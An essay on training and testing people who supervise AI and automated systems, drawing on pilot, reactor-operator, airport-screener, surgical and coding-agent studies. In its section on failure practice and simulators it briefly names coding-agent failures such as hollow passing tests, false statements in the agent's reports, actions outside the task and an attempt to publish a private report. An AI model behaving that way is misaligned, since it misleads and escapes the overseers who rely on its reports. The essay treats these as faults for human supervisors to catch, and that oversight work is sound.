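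The comparison is imperfect because programmers still need to check an agent's code, whereas the software that manages memory is so reliable that they rarely have to check it. One of the interviewed engineers worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to use AI safely. A senior colleague felt able to judge Claude's answers only because of years spent doing the work "the hard way", and thought that someone starting now would have to make a deliberate effort to learn. These views come from volunteers at the company that sells Claude, and concern models it has since replaced. Still, they show that the disagreement is about whether people can learn to recognise a good answer without having produced many themselves.

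Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, suggests that people don't need to be programmers to supervise AI coding work. A model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she could state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it got wrong. The study counted a success as verified if there was evidence for it, such as passing tests. Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

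Knowledge of the task helped most when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A software background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

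This is good evidence that understanding the task helps people get results from an agent, but weaker evidence that it makes them good supervisors. A session could count as a success because its tests passed or the user was satisfied, even if the user had missed a serious fault. The ratings are also partly circular, because a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so someone whose session happened to go smoothly may have looked more expert.

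A supervisor needs to know what a correct result looks like and be able to trace a wrong one to its cause, but probably doesn't need to match the machine's output or to have held the job it now does. A caseworker can leave the arithmetic to the benefits program, but has to know how the rules treat irregular earnings and be able to work through a claim from the payslips to find where the program went wrong. In some jobs, though, checking the work means doing it. A doctor checking whether the AI has missed a growth, for example, has to search for growths.

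AI can also help people acquire these skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to take an average person past about five-sixths of the others. The obvious difference from the maths tutor is that the learners did the work and the AI commented on it. It is unknown whether coaching would work as well for finding faults in code, but the developers who asked the chatbot only about concepts used it in a similar way.

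### The cost of staying in practice

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. An employer could schedule this. If a developer works without AI for four hours a fortnight and takes twice as long as with an agent, the employer loses two hours of output out of 80, or 2.5%. However fast the agent is, the loss can't exceed four hours, or 5%.

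None of these studies assigned people to regular unaided work and then tested how well they supervised. The closest evidence is that recent practice predicts how accurately pilots fly. What people practise also seems to matter. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in airline training coped no better with the failures, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures. A developer would probably gain more from spending four hours tracing unfamiliar faults than from spending them writing routine code.

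Unaided sessions also need some enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in the next pilot after a more explicit warning. Employees with deadlines have stronger reasons to cheat than these paid participants did. They may also have reasons to avoid practice altogether. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the obstacles to manual flying. Developers whose company ranks them by weekly output have a similar reason to avoid unaided practice, because it slows them down.

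Rotation moves people between supervising the work and doing it. *Flying the Needles* recommends more frequent switches between long-haul and short-haul flying, or a mixture of the two. Rotation adds little expense if the employer needs people to do some of the work by hand anyway, though each switch takes time for handover and relearning. It isn't possible if agents do all the work. The evidence is again indirect, because the study compared pilots on different fleets and did not follow the same pilots as they switched.

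Recording a prediction before seeing the AI's output helps supervisors learn from feedback, and it also gives them some practice during their normal work. A caseworker who handles 20 claims a day and spends three minutes predicting each decision would need an hour, or 12.5% of an eight-hour day. Doing this for a random fifth of the claims would take 12 minutes, or 2.5%. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, so predicting first should make the checking more independent straight away. Whether it also preserves skill is untested, though each prediction is in effect a short unaided exercise. The method doesn't suit an agent that writes thousands of lines of code, but a developer can still say what they think is causing a bug before asking the agent.

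Reserving some tasks for learners is the most expensive remedy. If an agent can finish a task with 20 minutes of a senior developer's attention, and a learner needs six hours plus an hour of the senior's time, the employer pays for seven hours of work instead of 20 minutes. This remedy also has the best evidence, since both randomised coding experiments found that people who did more of the work themselves understood more of it, at least on the same day. As companies hire fewer juniors, the cost of training each one may matter less than having nobody to replace the current supervisors.

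An employer may be able to reduce that loss of skill by letting learners use AI for explanations but not for writing or fixing code. The seven developers who did this in Shen and Tamkin's experiment scored 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes, no longer than the AI group as a whole. This doesn't prove that the method works, because only seven people used it and they chose it themselves. An employer could test it on the next group of recruits by assigning the method at random and giving everyone an unaided debugging task a month later.

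## Training supervisors and testing them

Practising without AI keeps up a supervisor's skill at the underlying work, but supervising takes separate practice. A caseworker who can work through any claim by hand may still approve whatever the benefits software recommends. Airlines and nuclear plants have trained people to supervise machines for decades, and their programmes follow roughly the same order. Trainers analyse the job, teach how the system works and how it fails, and have trainees practise on failures, first alone and then in teams. Trainees then take a test and return regularly for retraining.

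### Deciding what to teach

A task analysis lists the decisions a job requires and, for each one, what a person must know, how much time there is to make it, and what happens if it is wrong. In the benefits office, the analyst would go through real claims with experienced caseworkers and would probably find that the program proposes some wrong suspensions and misses some claims that need investigating. A caseworker can catch a wrong suspension by checking it against the claimant's payslips. To catch a missed claim, she has to look at claims the program has not flagged, and she is unlikely to do that if her job description only mentions approving and rejecting proposals.

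Supervisors notice when nobody has done this analysis. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran on checking an AI system's marking, participants wanted a clear account of their duties and of what the AI did well and badly. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI scored too highly, or to concentrate on borderline cases, rather than check every answer.

Trainees also need to learn how the system works, because rules of thumb cover only failures that someone has already seen. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) describe a 1988 study of fault-finding by Patrick and Haines. Trainees who had learned diagnostic rules did as well on familiar faults as those who had learned how the components functioned, but worse on new ones. A caseworker who knows that the program estimates income from the last three payslips can work out that it will misjudge the income of someone who is paid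 only in term time, even without a rule for such cases.

This kind of teaching has limits with a language model, because even its makers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer. Trainers therefore have to rely more on records of past failures. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that employers teach people to recognise signs of their own fatigue.

### Practice on failures

People check a system more carefully after seeing it fail than after being warned that it might. Researchers in Berlin showed this with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which runs by itself until something breaks. An automated aid then raises the alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and recent trends.

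Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) warned all 24 trainees that the aid could be wrong, but let only some experience wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced careless acceptance but did not eliminate it. The people who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

The improvement was also narrow. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, published by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey that same year, notes that experiencing wrong diagnoses had not made people look at the system more often while the aid was silent. The paper reports a second experiment, in which the aid gave no wrong diagnoses during training but failed to report two of the ten faults that one group of trainees faced. The other group was only told that failures were possible.

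In the test that followed, the aid first missed a fault after nine correct alarms. Of the 10 people who had only been warned, 8 overlooked the fault, compared with 2 of the 11 who had experienced misses. The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, however, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, so practice on missed faults did not appear to prepare people for wrong diagnoses.

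When the aid missed another fault, the gap almost disappeared, with 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group overlooking it. The warned group had apparently learned from the earlier miss. So people can learn on the job that an aid misses faults, but in a hospital or a benefits office the first failure harms someone else.

Two years later, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulation (*Misuse of automation*). The aid gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Some students worked for two hours and dealt with 20 correct diagnoses between the two failures, and those who had seen the early failure were still checking more than the others at the end. Nobody tested the students weeks later, so these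 experiments don't show how often people need to repeat the practice.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had called up all the information that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed to have looked at it without taking it in. An employer therefore can't rely on a log of which screens a supervisor opened to show that the supervisor checked anything.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with Manzey's own experiments, which show only that training makes the bias less common. It's reasonable to expect failure practice to reduce errors, but that doesn't justify removing other safeguards.

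Trainees need separate practice with each type of failure in the task analysis. Caseworkers should practice on both wrong suspensions and overlooked claims. People supervising a coding agent might practice on faulty code, tests that pass without testing anything, false statements in the agent's reports, and actions outside the task. If they train only on faulty code, they may learn to read code carefully but accept the agent's reports without checking them.

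### Doctors who followed wrong advice after training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which doctors had seen errors then scored the answers.

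| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect the doctors' work on those three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the score probably fell further among doctors who read the wrong advice.

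After 20 hours of instruction, some of it in critical evaluation, doctors in the trial were still vulnerable to wrong AI advice that they were free to ignore. A certificate from such a course therefore doesn't give an employer evidence that somebody can supervise AI. The course may still have helped, because untrained doctors might have done worse, and the trial included none. The trial also doesn't show whether doctors would have been better off without AI, because all of them had access to it.

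*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, tested whether a warning at the moment of decision helps. The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

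That is a useful gain, roughly half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models. The doctors may have scored higher because the light made them think again, or because they simply followed it, which would not be a gain in judgement. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green. A trial in which the light is sometimes wrong would help to separate the two explanations.

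Some medical schools are starting earlier and combining instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did an exercise with a chatbot.

### Simulators and crew training

A simulator lets people practise handling failures that are too rare or too dangerous to arrange in real work. Airline pilots in Europe normally take a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where examiners can simulate an engine failure during take-off. Hays and colleagues (1992) pooled the results of 26 experiments on flight simulators and found that training in both a simulator and an aircraft consistently worked better for jet pilots than training in an aircraft alone.

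Simulator practice can become too predictable, though. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in every pilot's regular training. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when an emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergency came as a surprise. They had practised responding to each emergency but had little practice in recognising it, because in training they always knew what was coming.

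A simulator for supervising a coding agent should be cheap to build, since the real work already happens on a screen. The trainer can start an agent on a test copy of the system and insert a failure, such as an attempt to publish a private report, at a point the trainee can't predict. In some sessions nothing should go wrong. Otherwise trainees learn to expect a failure every time and spend the session hunting for it, which they won't do in their normal work.

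Pilots also train as crews. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not get the captain to act in time. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. After this and similar accidents, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains people to share what they know, divide the work, and question a colleague's decision clearly enough that the colleague takes notice. Crews typically discuss real accidents in a classroom, then fly a complete simulated flight without interruption and review it with the instructor.

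O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations of this training. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a moderate effect on knowledge, but too little evidence to say whether the training reduced accidents. Crews who speak up earlier probably crash less often, but airline crashes are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of flights to detect a difference.

People who supervise AI in teams could train in a similar way. Two developers might rehearse a release, with one in charge and the other given a log entry suggesting the agent changed something it shouldn't have. The trainer would note whether the second developer mentions the entry, how specific the warning is, and whether the first developer stops to look.

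### Licensing reactor operators

Nuclear reactor operators must meet some of the strictest requirements of any supervisors. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator for a particular plant, for six years at a time. Preparing for a first licence commonly takes 18 months to two years. Candidates then take a 75-question written exam, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test. In the operating test, examiners watch them handle failures in a simulator of their plant's control room and ask them to carry out or explain other tasks. Candidates for a senior licence, which allows them to direct other operators, answer another 25 questions in the written exam.

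Operators take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in every requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer shifts must complete at least 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction before returning to normal duty.

The evidence that licensing prevents accidents is indirect. The Commission tightened its requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades, but plants also improved their equipment, procedures and management, and there were no unlicensed operators to compare with the licensed ones. The examinations identify candidates who can't handle a simulated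 failure. The experiment with the 18 pilots suggests that how well they predict performance in a real failure depends on how much the simulated failures surprise people.

An employer who copies this system for AI supervisors should retrain them after each model update as well as at fixed intervals. A reactor changes little from year to year, but an employer may replace an AI model every three months, so a supervisor tested once a year would never be tested on three of the four versions. Two hours of practice on each version is eight hours a year, about 0.4% of a full-time job. The rule about minimum hours is easier to copy, because the employer only has to track who has supervised the AI recently.

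### Testing with seeded errors

A scheduled examination shows how people perform when they know they are being tested. To find out how they perform on an ordinary day, an employer can use seeded errors, known faults deliberately placed in the work. The experiment in which most software testers approved a dangerous command used this method.

Airports have the most experience with this method. Many of their X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the machine displays a message when the screener catches an inserted threat, fails to catch one in time, or raises an alarm over a bag with no inserted threat.

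Screeners almost never meet a real bomb, so they would get almost no feedback without seeding. Seeding also counters people's tendency to become less inclined to report threats when they rarely meet one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted threats on average, and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. At many airports, a screener whose rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test in reading X-ray images before returning to work.

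A benefits office could place a few wrong suspensions among the program's real proposals each week. It would have to make sure that approving one could never stop anybody's payment. It should also keep a list of the planted cases, hidden from supervisors, so that it can remove them all afterwards.

Suppose a caseworker catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, or 75%. With so few errors, the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%. If the office sets a pass mark of 70% on this test, someone whose true rate is 75% will fail about 18% of the time, and someone whose true rate is 60% will pass about 13% of the time. The office would need about 290 seeded errors to narrow the interval to five percentage points either side. At one per working day, that would take more than a year, and the employer may have replaced the program several times by then. Pooling results from 20 caseworkers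 would achieve the same precision in about three weeks, but only for the group's average catch rate.

### Why the catch rate alone misleads

A caseworker could catch every seeded error by rejecting every case, so the office also needs to know her false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases she flags as wrong. If she flags 40 of 400 sound cases, her false-alarm rate is 10%.

Signal detection theory combines these two rates. It assumes that each case looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor, who flags every case above some level of suspicion. Faulty cases look more suspicious on average, but some sound cases look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The supervisor's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the difference in how suspicious the average faulty case and the average sound case look, measured in standard deviations. A supervisor who can't tell faulty cases from sound ones at all has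 a *d*′ of zero.

The formula is *d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this caseworker, *z*(0.75) is 0.674 and *z*(0.10) is −1.282, so *d*′ is 0.674 + 1.282, or about 1.96. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for sound and faulty cases, which is only roughly true. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for her *d*′ runs from about 1.5 to 2.4.

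The table compares her, as caseworker A, with two colleagues. The last two columns show what would happen in 1,000 cases if 10 were faulty.

| Caseworker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Faulty cases caught | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 7.5 | 99 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 9 | 495 |
| C | 53% | 3% | 1.96 | 5.3 | 30 |

B catches the most faulty cases, but only by flagging half of all cases, and is the worst of the three at telling sound cases from faulty ones. C tells them apart as well as A does, but has a higher threshold for flagging a case. An office that looked only at catch rates would rank B first and send C for retraining, even though C doesn't need lessons in recognising errors. A manager should explain to C how much suspicion is enough to flag a case, and find out whether C holds back because somebody complains about every false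 alarm.

How readily people should flag a case depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose following up each flagged case takes half an hour, at £25 an hour. Compared with C, A catches 2.2 more errors and flags about 69 more sound cases, so each extra error caught costs roughly £400. If each error would cost a claimant £800, A's level of suspicion is better than C's. Going from A's results to B's costs about £3,300 for each extra error caught, which would be hard to justify unless the errors were far more serious. *d*′ can't show how readily people should flag cases, because it leaves out both the costs and how common errors are.

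### When staff can recognise the test

Seeded errors measure supervision only if they resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% of the images either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

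Obvious fakes inflate the catch rate. If 12 of the caseworker's 40 seeded errors were obvious fakes and she caught all 12, her 30 catches include only 18 of the other 28 errors, or 64%. She may also start looking for signs of a fake instead of signs of an error, which is a greater danger because her score would rise while her supervision got worse. In a benefits office, seeded claims might stand out because they have no correspondence attached or always arrive on a Monday. In code, a fault that a colleague inserted by hand may not match the agent's style.

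The best source of seeded errors is the log of real ones. An office can take a suspension that turned out to be wrong, change the identifying details and put it back among the new proposals. To check that the seeded cases don't stand out, it can ask a few experienced caseworkers to pick them out of a mixed batch without judging whether the suspensions are right. If they do better than chance, the cases need more work. The office should retire used cases before people start to remember them, as examiners do with old questions.

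Even realistic seeded errors cover only the kinds of error that somebody knows about. The office can compare its seeded results with errors found in other ways, such as through successful appeals. If caseworkers catch 90% of the seeded errors but had approved most of the suspensions that claimants later overturned, the seeded errors are probably too easy or of the wrong kind. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the caseworkers because the errors they catch never reach an appeal, so the office should look at the kinds of error and at whether the number of successful appeals is falling.

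### What EU law asks of supervisors

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for supervising a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign supervision to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

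The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. If other product laws already give equal or better protection, the European Commission may limit some of the requirements for those products, including Article 14. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly, though the Act has a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use.

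The amendment also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

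Even the stricter version would not have ensured good supervision. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The doctors in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours on such material and still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

The requirement in Article 26 is more demanding, but the Act doesn't define "necessary competence". It sets no minimum training hours, exam, pass mark or retesting interval, and it doesn't require deployers to measure how many errors their supervisors catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for listing what supervisors must be able to do with little attention to whether people can realistically do it at every decision. Until regulators, courts or technical standards specify what competence requires, one employer may decide that a two-hour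 video is enough while another requires months of supervised practice.

Some of this vagueness is justified, because the Act covers systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices, and no single examination could suit all their supervisors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can be precise because it licenses people for one type of work at a known plant. But the Act could still have required each deployer to set a standard for its own system, test its supervisors against it and keep the results for inspectors. A benefits office that wants to do this before December 2027 could require each caseworker to pass a practice session on the current version of the program that includes both wrong suspensions and overlooked claims. It could also record catch rates and false alarms for the whole team every month.

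## How experienced supervisors teach newcomers

When a test shows that a new caseworker misses wrong suspensions, he still has to learn how an experienced colleague finds them. If the office asked that colleague to write down what she does, she would probably explain the rules well enough but get stuck on why one payslip made her suspicious and another didn't.

### What a manual leaves out

Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to say which features they went by.

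People need skill to apply a rule, so writing more rules isn't enough. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) points out that someone solving an equation has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week, but may mean something else in the next equation. Nobody learns this from a list, which would have to be endless to be complete.

Collins studied how physicists copied a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The following year he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he met had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that copied the laser had visited or telephoned one that already had it working, or had taken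 on somebody who knew how to build it.

Secrecy is part of the explanation. Some scientists published enough to prove what they had done but withheld details, or answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. But even the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory could tell only from experience that another group's success depended on a property of its transformer that people then thought unimportant. Nobody could have put that in a manual beforehand. When an American group finally had a detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, it began by phoning the authors.

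This kind of gap can last a long time. Western scientists took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000). A caseworker needs an experienced person beside him even more than a physicist does, because the physicist finds out he has missed something when the laser doesn't work, while the caseworker approves the suspension and moves on.

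### Taking over the work a piece at a time

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued in *Situated Learning* (1991) that newcomers learn a trade by doing small but real parts of it among experienced people, then gradually taking on more. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. Lave had studied apprentice tailors, who sewed together pieces that somebody else had cut before they learned to cut cloth themselves. They therefore knew how a garment fitted together before they started cutting, when a mistake could ruin the material.

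An apprentice tailor can watch the master's hands, but someone who watches an experienced caseworker look at a screen for two minutes and click a button can't see how she decided. In 1989, Allan Collins (a different Collins), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed "cognitive apprenticeship", in which experts make their thinking visible to learners. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later article for the American Federation of Teachers, defines its six methods: modelling, coaching, scaffolding, articulation, reflection and exploration.

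Suppose the benefits program proposes to stop a hospital cleaner's payment because her income doubled in March. The mentor demonstrates the review by thinking aloud. She first suspects a second job, finds only one employer, then notices that the cleaner is paid every four weeks and that two paydays fell in March. Her wrong guess is an important part of the demonstration. Alan Schoenfeld, who taught mathematics this way, invited students to bring him difficult problems, so they sometimes saw him get stuck. A mentor should likewise review some claims she hasn't seen before, because a rehearsed example doesn't show newcomers how she searches for an explanation.

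Next she coaches the newcomer, watching him review a claim and giving him a hint if he passes over the pay dates. Schoenfeld used to ask his students what they were doing, why, and how it would help them solve the problem. The same questions work for someone checking payslips.

Scaffolding is help with the parts of the work a newcomer can't yet manage. The mentor might look up the law on irregular earnings herself and give him a card with the question "What else could explain the change in income?" Once he asks that without prompting, she takes the card away. If she leaves it, he may start filling it in without thinking.

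For articulation, the newcomer explains each decision, including decisions to accept the program's proposal, before he hears the supervisor's explanation. "The program is usually right about income" doesn't count as a reason, because it would justify accepting every claim. For reflection, they review the same ten claims separately and look for the point where their reasoning first differed, even where they reached the same answer. For exploration, the newcomer finds a problem that nobody has set. He might pull out claims that the program left alone from people paid every four weeks, to see whether it makes the opposite mistake in other months.

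The measured results come from schools. Marlene Scardamalia, Carl Bereiter and colleagues had a teacher plan essays aloud using prompt cards, and pupils then learned to do the same. The pupils spent ten times as long planning, and when they had unlimited time, judges rated the thinking in their essays significantly better than that in other pupils' essays. Because the lessons combined several methods, this result doesn't show which ones helped. It is also unclear how far the result applies to a caseworker who has 50 claims a day and can't spend ten times as long on each. AFT advises against using the approach for rote learning, so the office can still teach its form codes from a manual.

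### Stories about faults

A mentor can demonstrate only the faults that turn up while the newcomer is there. Xerox's photocopier technicians learned about many other faults from stories. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the company's research centre, trained as a technician in the 1980s and then followed technicians at work. Brand retells Orr's findings in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*.

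Xerox gave its technicians manuals with decision trees that showed which test to do next and which part to replace, but not why. The engineers couldn't cover faults that appeared after they had written the manuals. Technicians therefore spent breakfasts and breaks telling each other what Orr called war stories, always about problems that had been hard to solve.

In one of these, Xerox had introduced a new circuit board. With the old board, a short in one of the parts that control the copier's electric fields would burn out the board. The new board survived such a short, but the machine crashed and displayed an error code that had many possible causes, so technicians replaced the wrong components. Two technicians looked for the fault for four hours. Eventually they kept the machine running long enough for a second code to appear, which led them to the bad part.

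A listener learns the answer, and also that an upgrade can change the signs of an old fault and that it sometimes helps to let a machine fail again. Another technician began a repair by searching the wastepaper bin, because the spoiled copies were better evidence than the customer's description. A newcomer supervising an AI system could similarly start by reading the outputs that colleagues have rejected.

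Xerox later built a database of tips called Eureka. Technicians submitted a problem, its cause and a solution, and experienced colleagues checked each tip before it went out. A French trial compared 40 technicians who had an early version with 40 similar technicians who didn't. After two months, those with Eureka spent about 10% less money on parts and about 10% less time on each repair. The trial is good evidence that sharing tips saves money, but it doesn't show that anyone got better at diagnosing faults that weren't in the database.

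Cox (2007) argues in *Reproducing Knowledge* that the database lost much of what Orr had described. Technicians had worked out explanations together, adapted each story to the listener and discussed the quirks of particular machines and customers. A three-part entry has no room for the four wasted hours, the most instructive part of the circuit-board story. A benefits office probably needs both a searchable log of the program's known errors and a regular half-hour meeting where someone explains to the others how they found an error, including the false leads.

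It may have to schedule that half-hour. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals will consult each other less when an AI system gives them answers that sound certain. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but a caseworker who can ask a chatbot has one less reason to ask a colleague.

### How surgical robots left trainees watching

Apprenticeship works only if the newcomer gets to do some of the work. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) describes what happened to trainee surgeons (residents) when hospitals introduced robots. Beane spent two years at five American hospitals and watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), SurgRob's repost of his magazine article. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 other leading teaching hospitals, and residents whom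 those surgeons considered either high-performing or average.

In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs someone else's hands in the patient for most of the work, so residents get practice whether or not anyone sets out to teach them. With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet away, controls all four arms and can do the whole operation alone. In *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows*, Beane (2018) reports that residents either stood at the bedside removing smoke and fluid or sat at a second console, watching and waiting for a turn.

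Residents learning robotic surgery got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told UC Santa Barbara, his university. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure, or about 6% of it. Courtney Green cites a study in which 63% of general surgery residents had taken part in a robotic operation but only 18% had used the console.

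The practice residents got was also worse. In robotic surgery, senior surgeons corrected residents often and publicly, and could take back control by tapping a screen. One resident compared losing control of the robot to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, a resident who made a mistake usually kept working in some role.

InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports Beane's estimate that no more than one in five residents at top institutions became competent at robotic surgery. He based the estimate on interviews and observation, not test results. All the residents could legally perform robotic surgery once they had finished their training.

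Beane calls what the successful residents did "shadow learning", because it went against the norms of medical training and nobody discussed it openly. Some specialised in robotics very early, sometimes before medical school, at the expense of general training. Others rehearsed alone. One watched an hour-long video of a procedure about 200 times, and many stayed into the evening to use the simulator, which ran only on the real console, so they had to wait until that was free. But the videos mostly showed operations that went well, and some senior surgeons complained that too little went wrong in the simulator.

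Successful residents also found ways to operate with little supervision, near the limit of their ability and often against hospital policy. Some worked for star surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part. Others moved to hospitals with less experience of robots, where the senior surgeons trusted anyone from an elite programme and were less able to notice poor work. The residents were often tense, but they learned to recover from their mistakes.

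These methods had drawbacks. Residents who specialised early were poorly prepared for operations that go wrong, when the surgeon has to remove the robot and open the patient up. Surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate well, so the others fell further behind. Patients carried the risk when a resident sought out a less watchful surgeon, and they presumably didn't know this was happening.

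Beane's evidence doesn't prove that shadow learning made these residents good. The most talented or determined residents may have sought extra practice, and a small early advantage would have brought them more time at the console. This doesn't affect the main finding that the old way of learning relied on the trainee's help, which the robot made unnecessary.

Hospitals have had years to respond. UCSF (2025) now expects its residents to practise on simulators, but the senior surgeon still decides whether they operate. *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* (Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that surgeons have yet to agree on a universal training pathway. *Bridging the knowledge gap in urology residency* (Coriaty, Raiche and Lusty, 2026) says dedicated courses are still needed.

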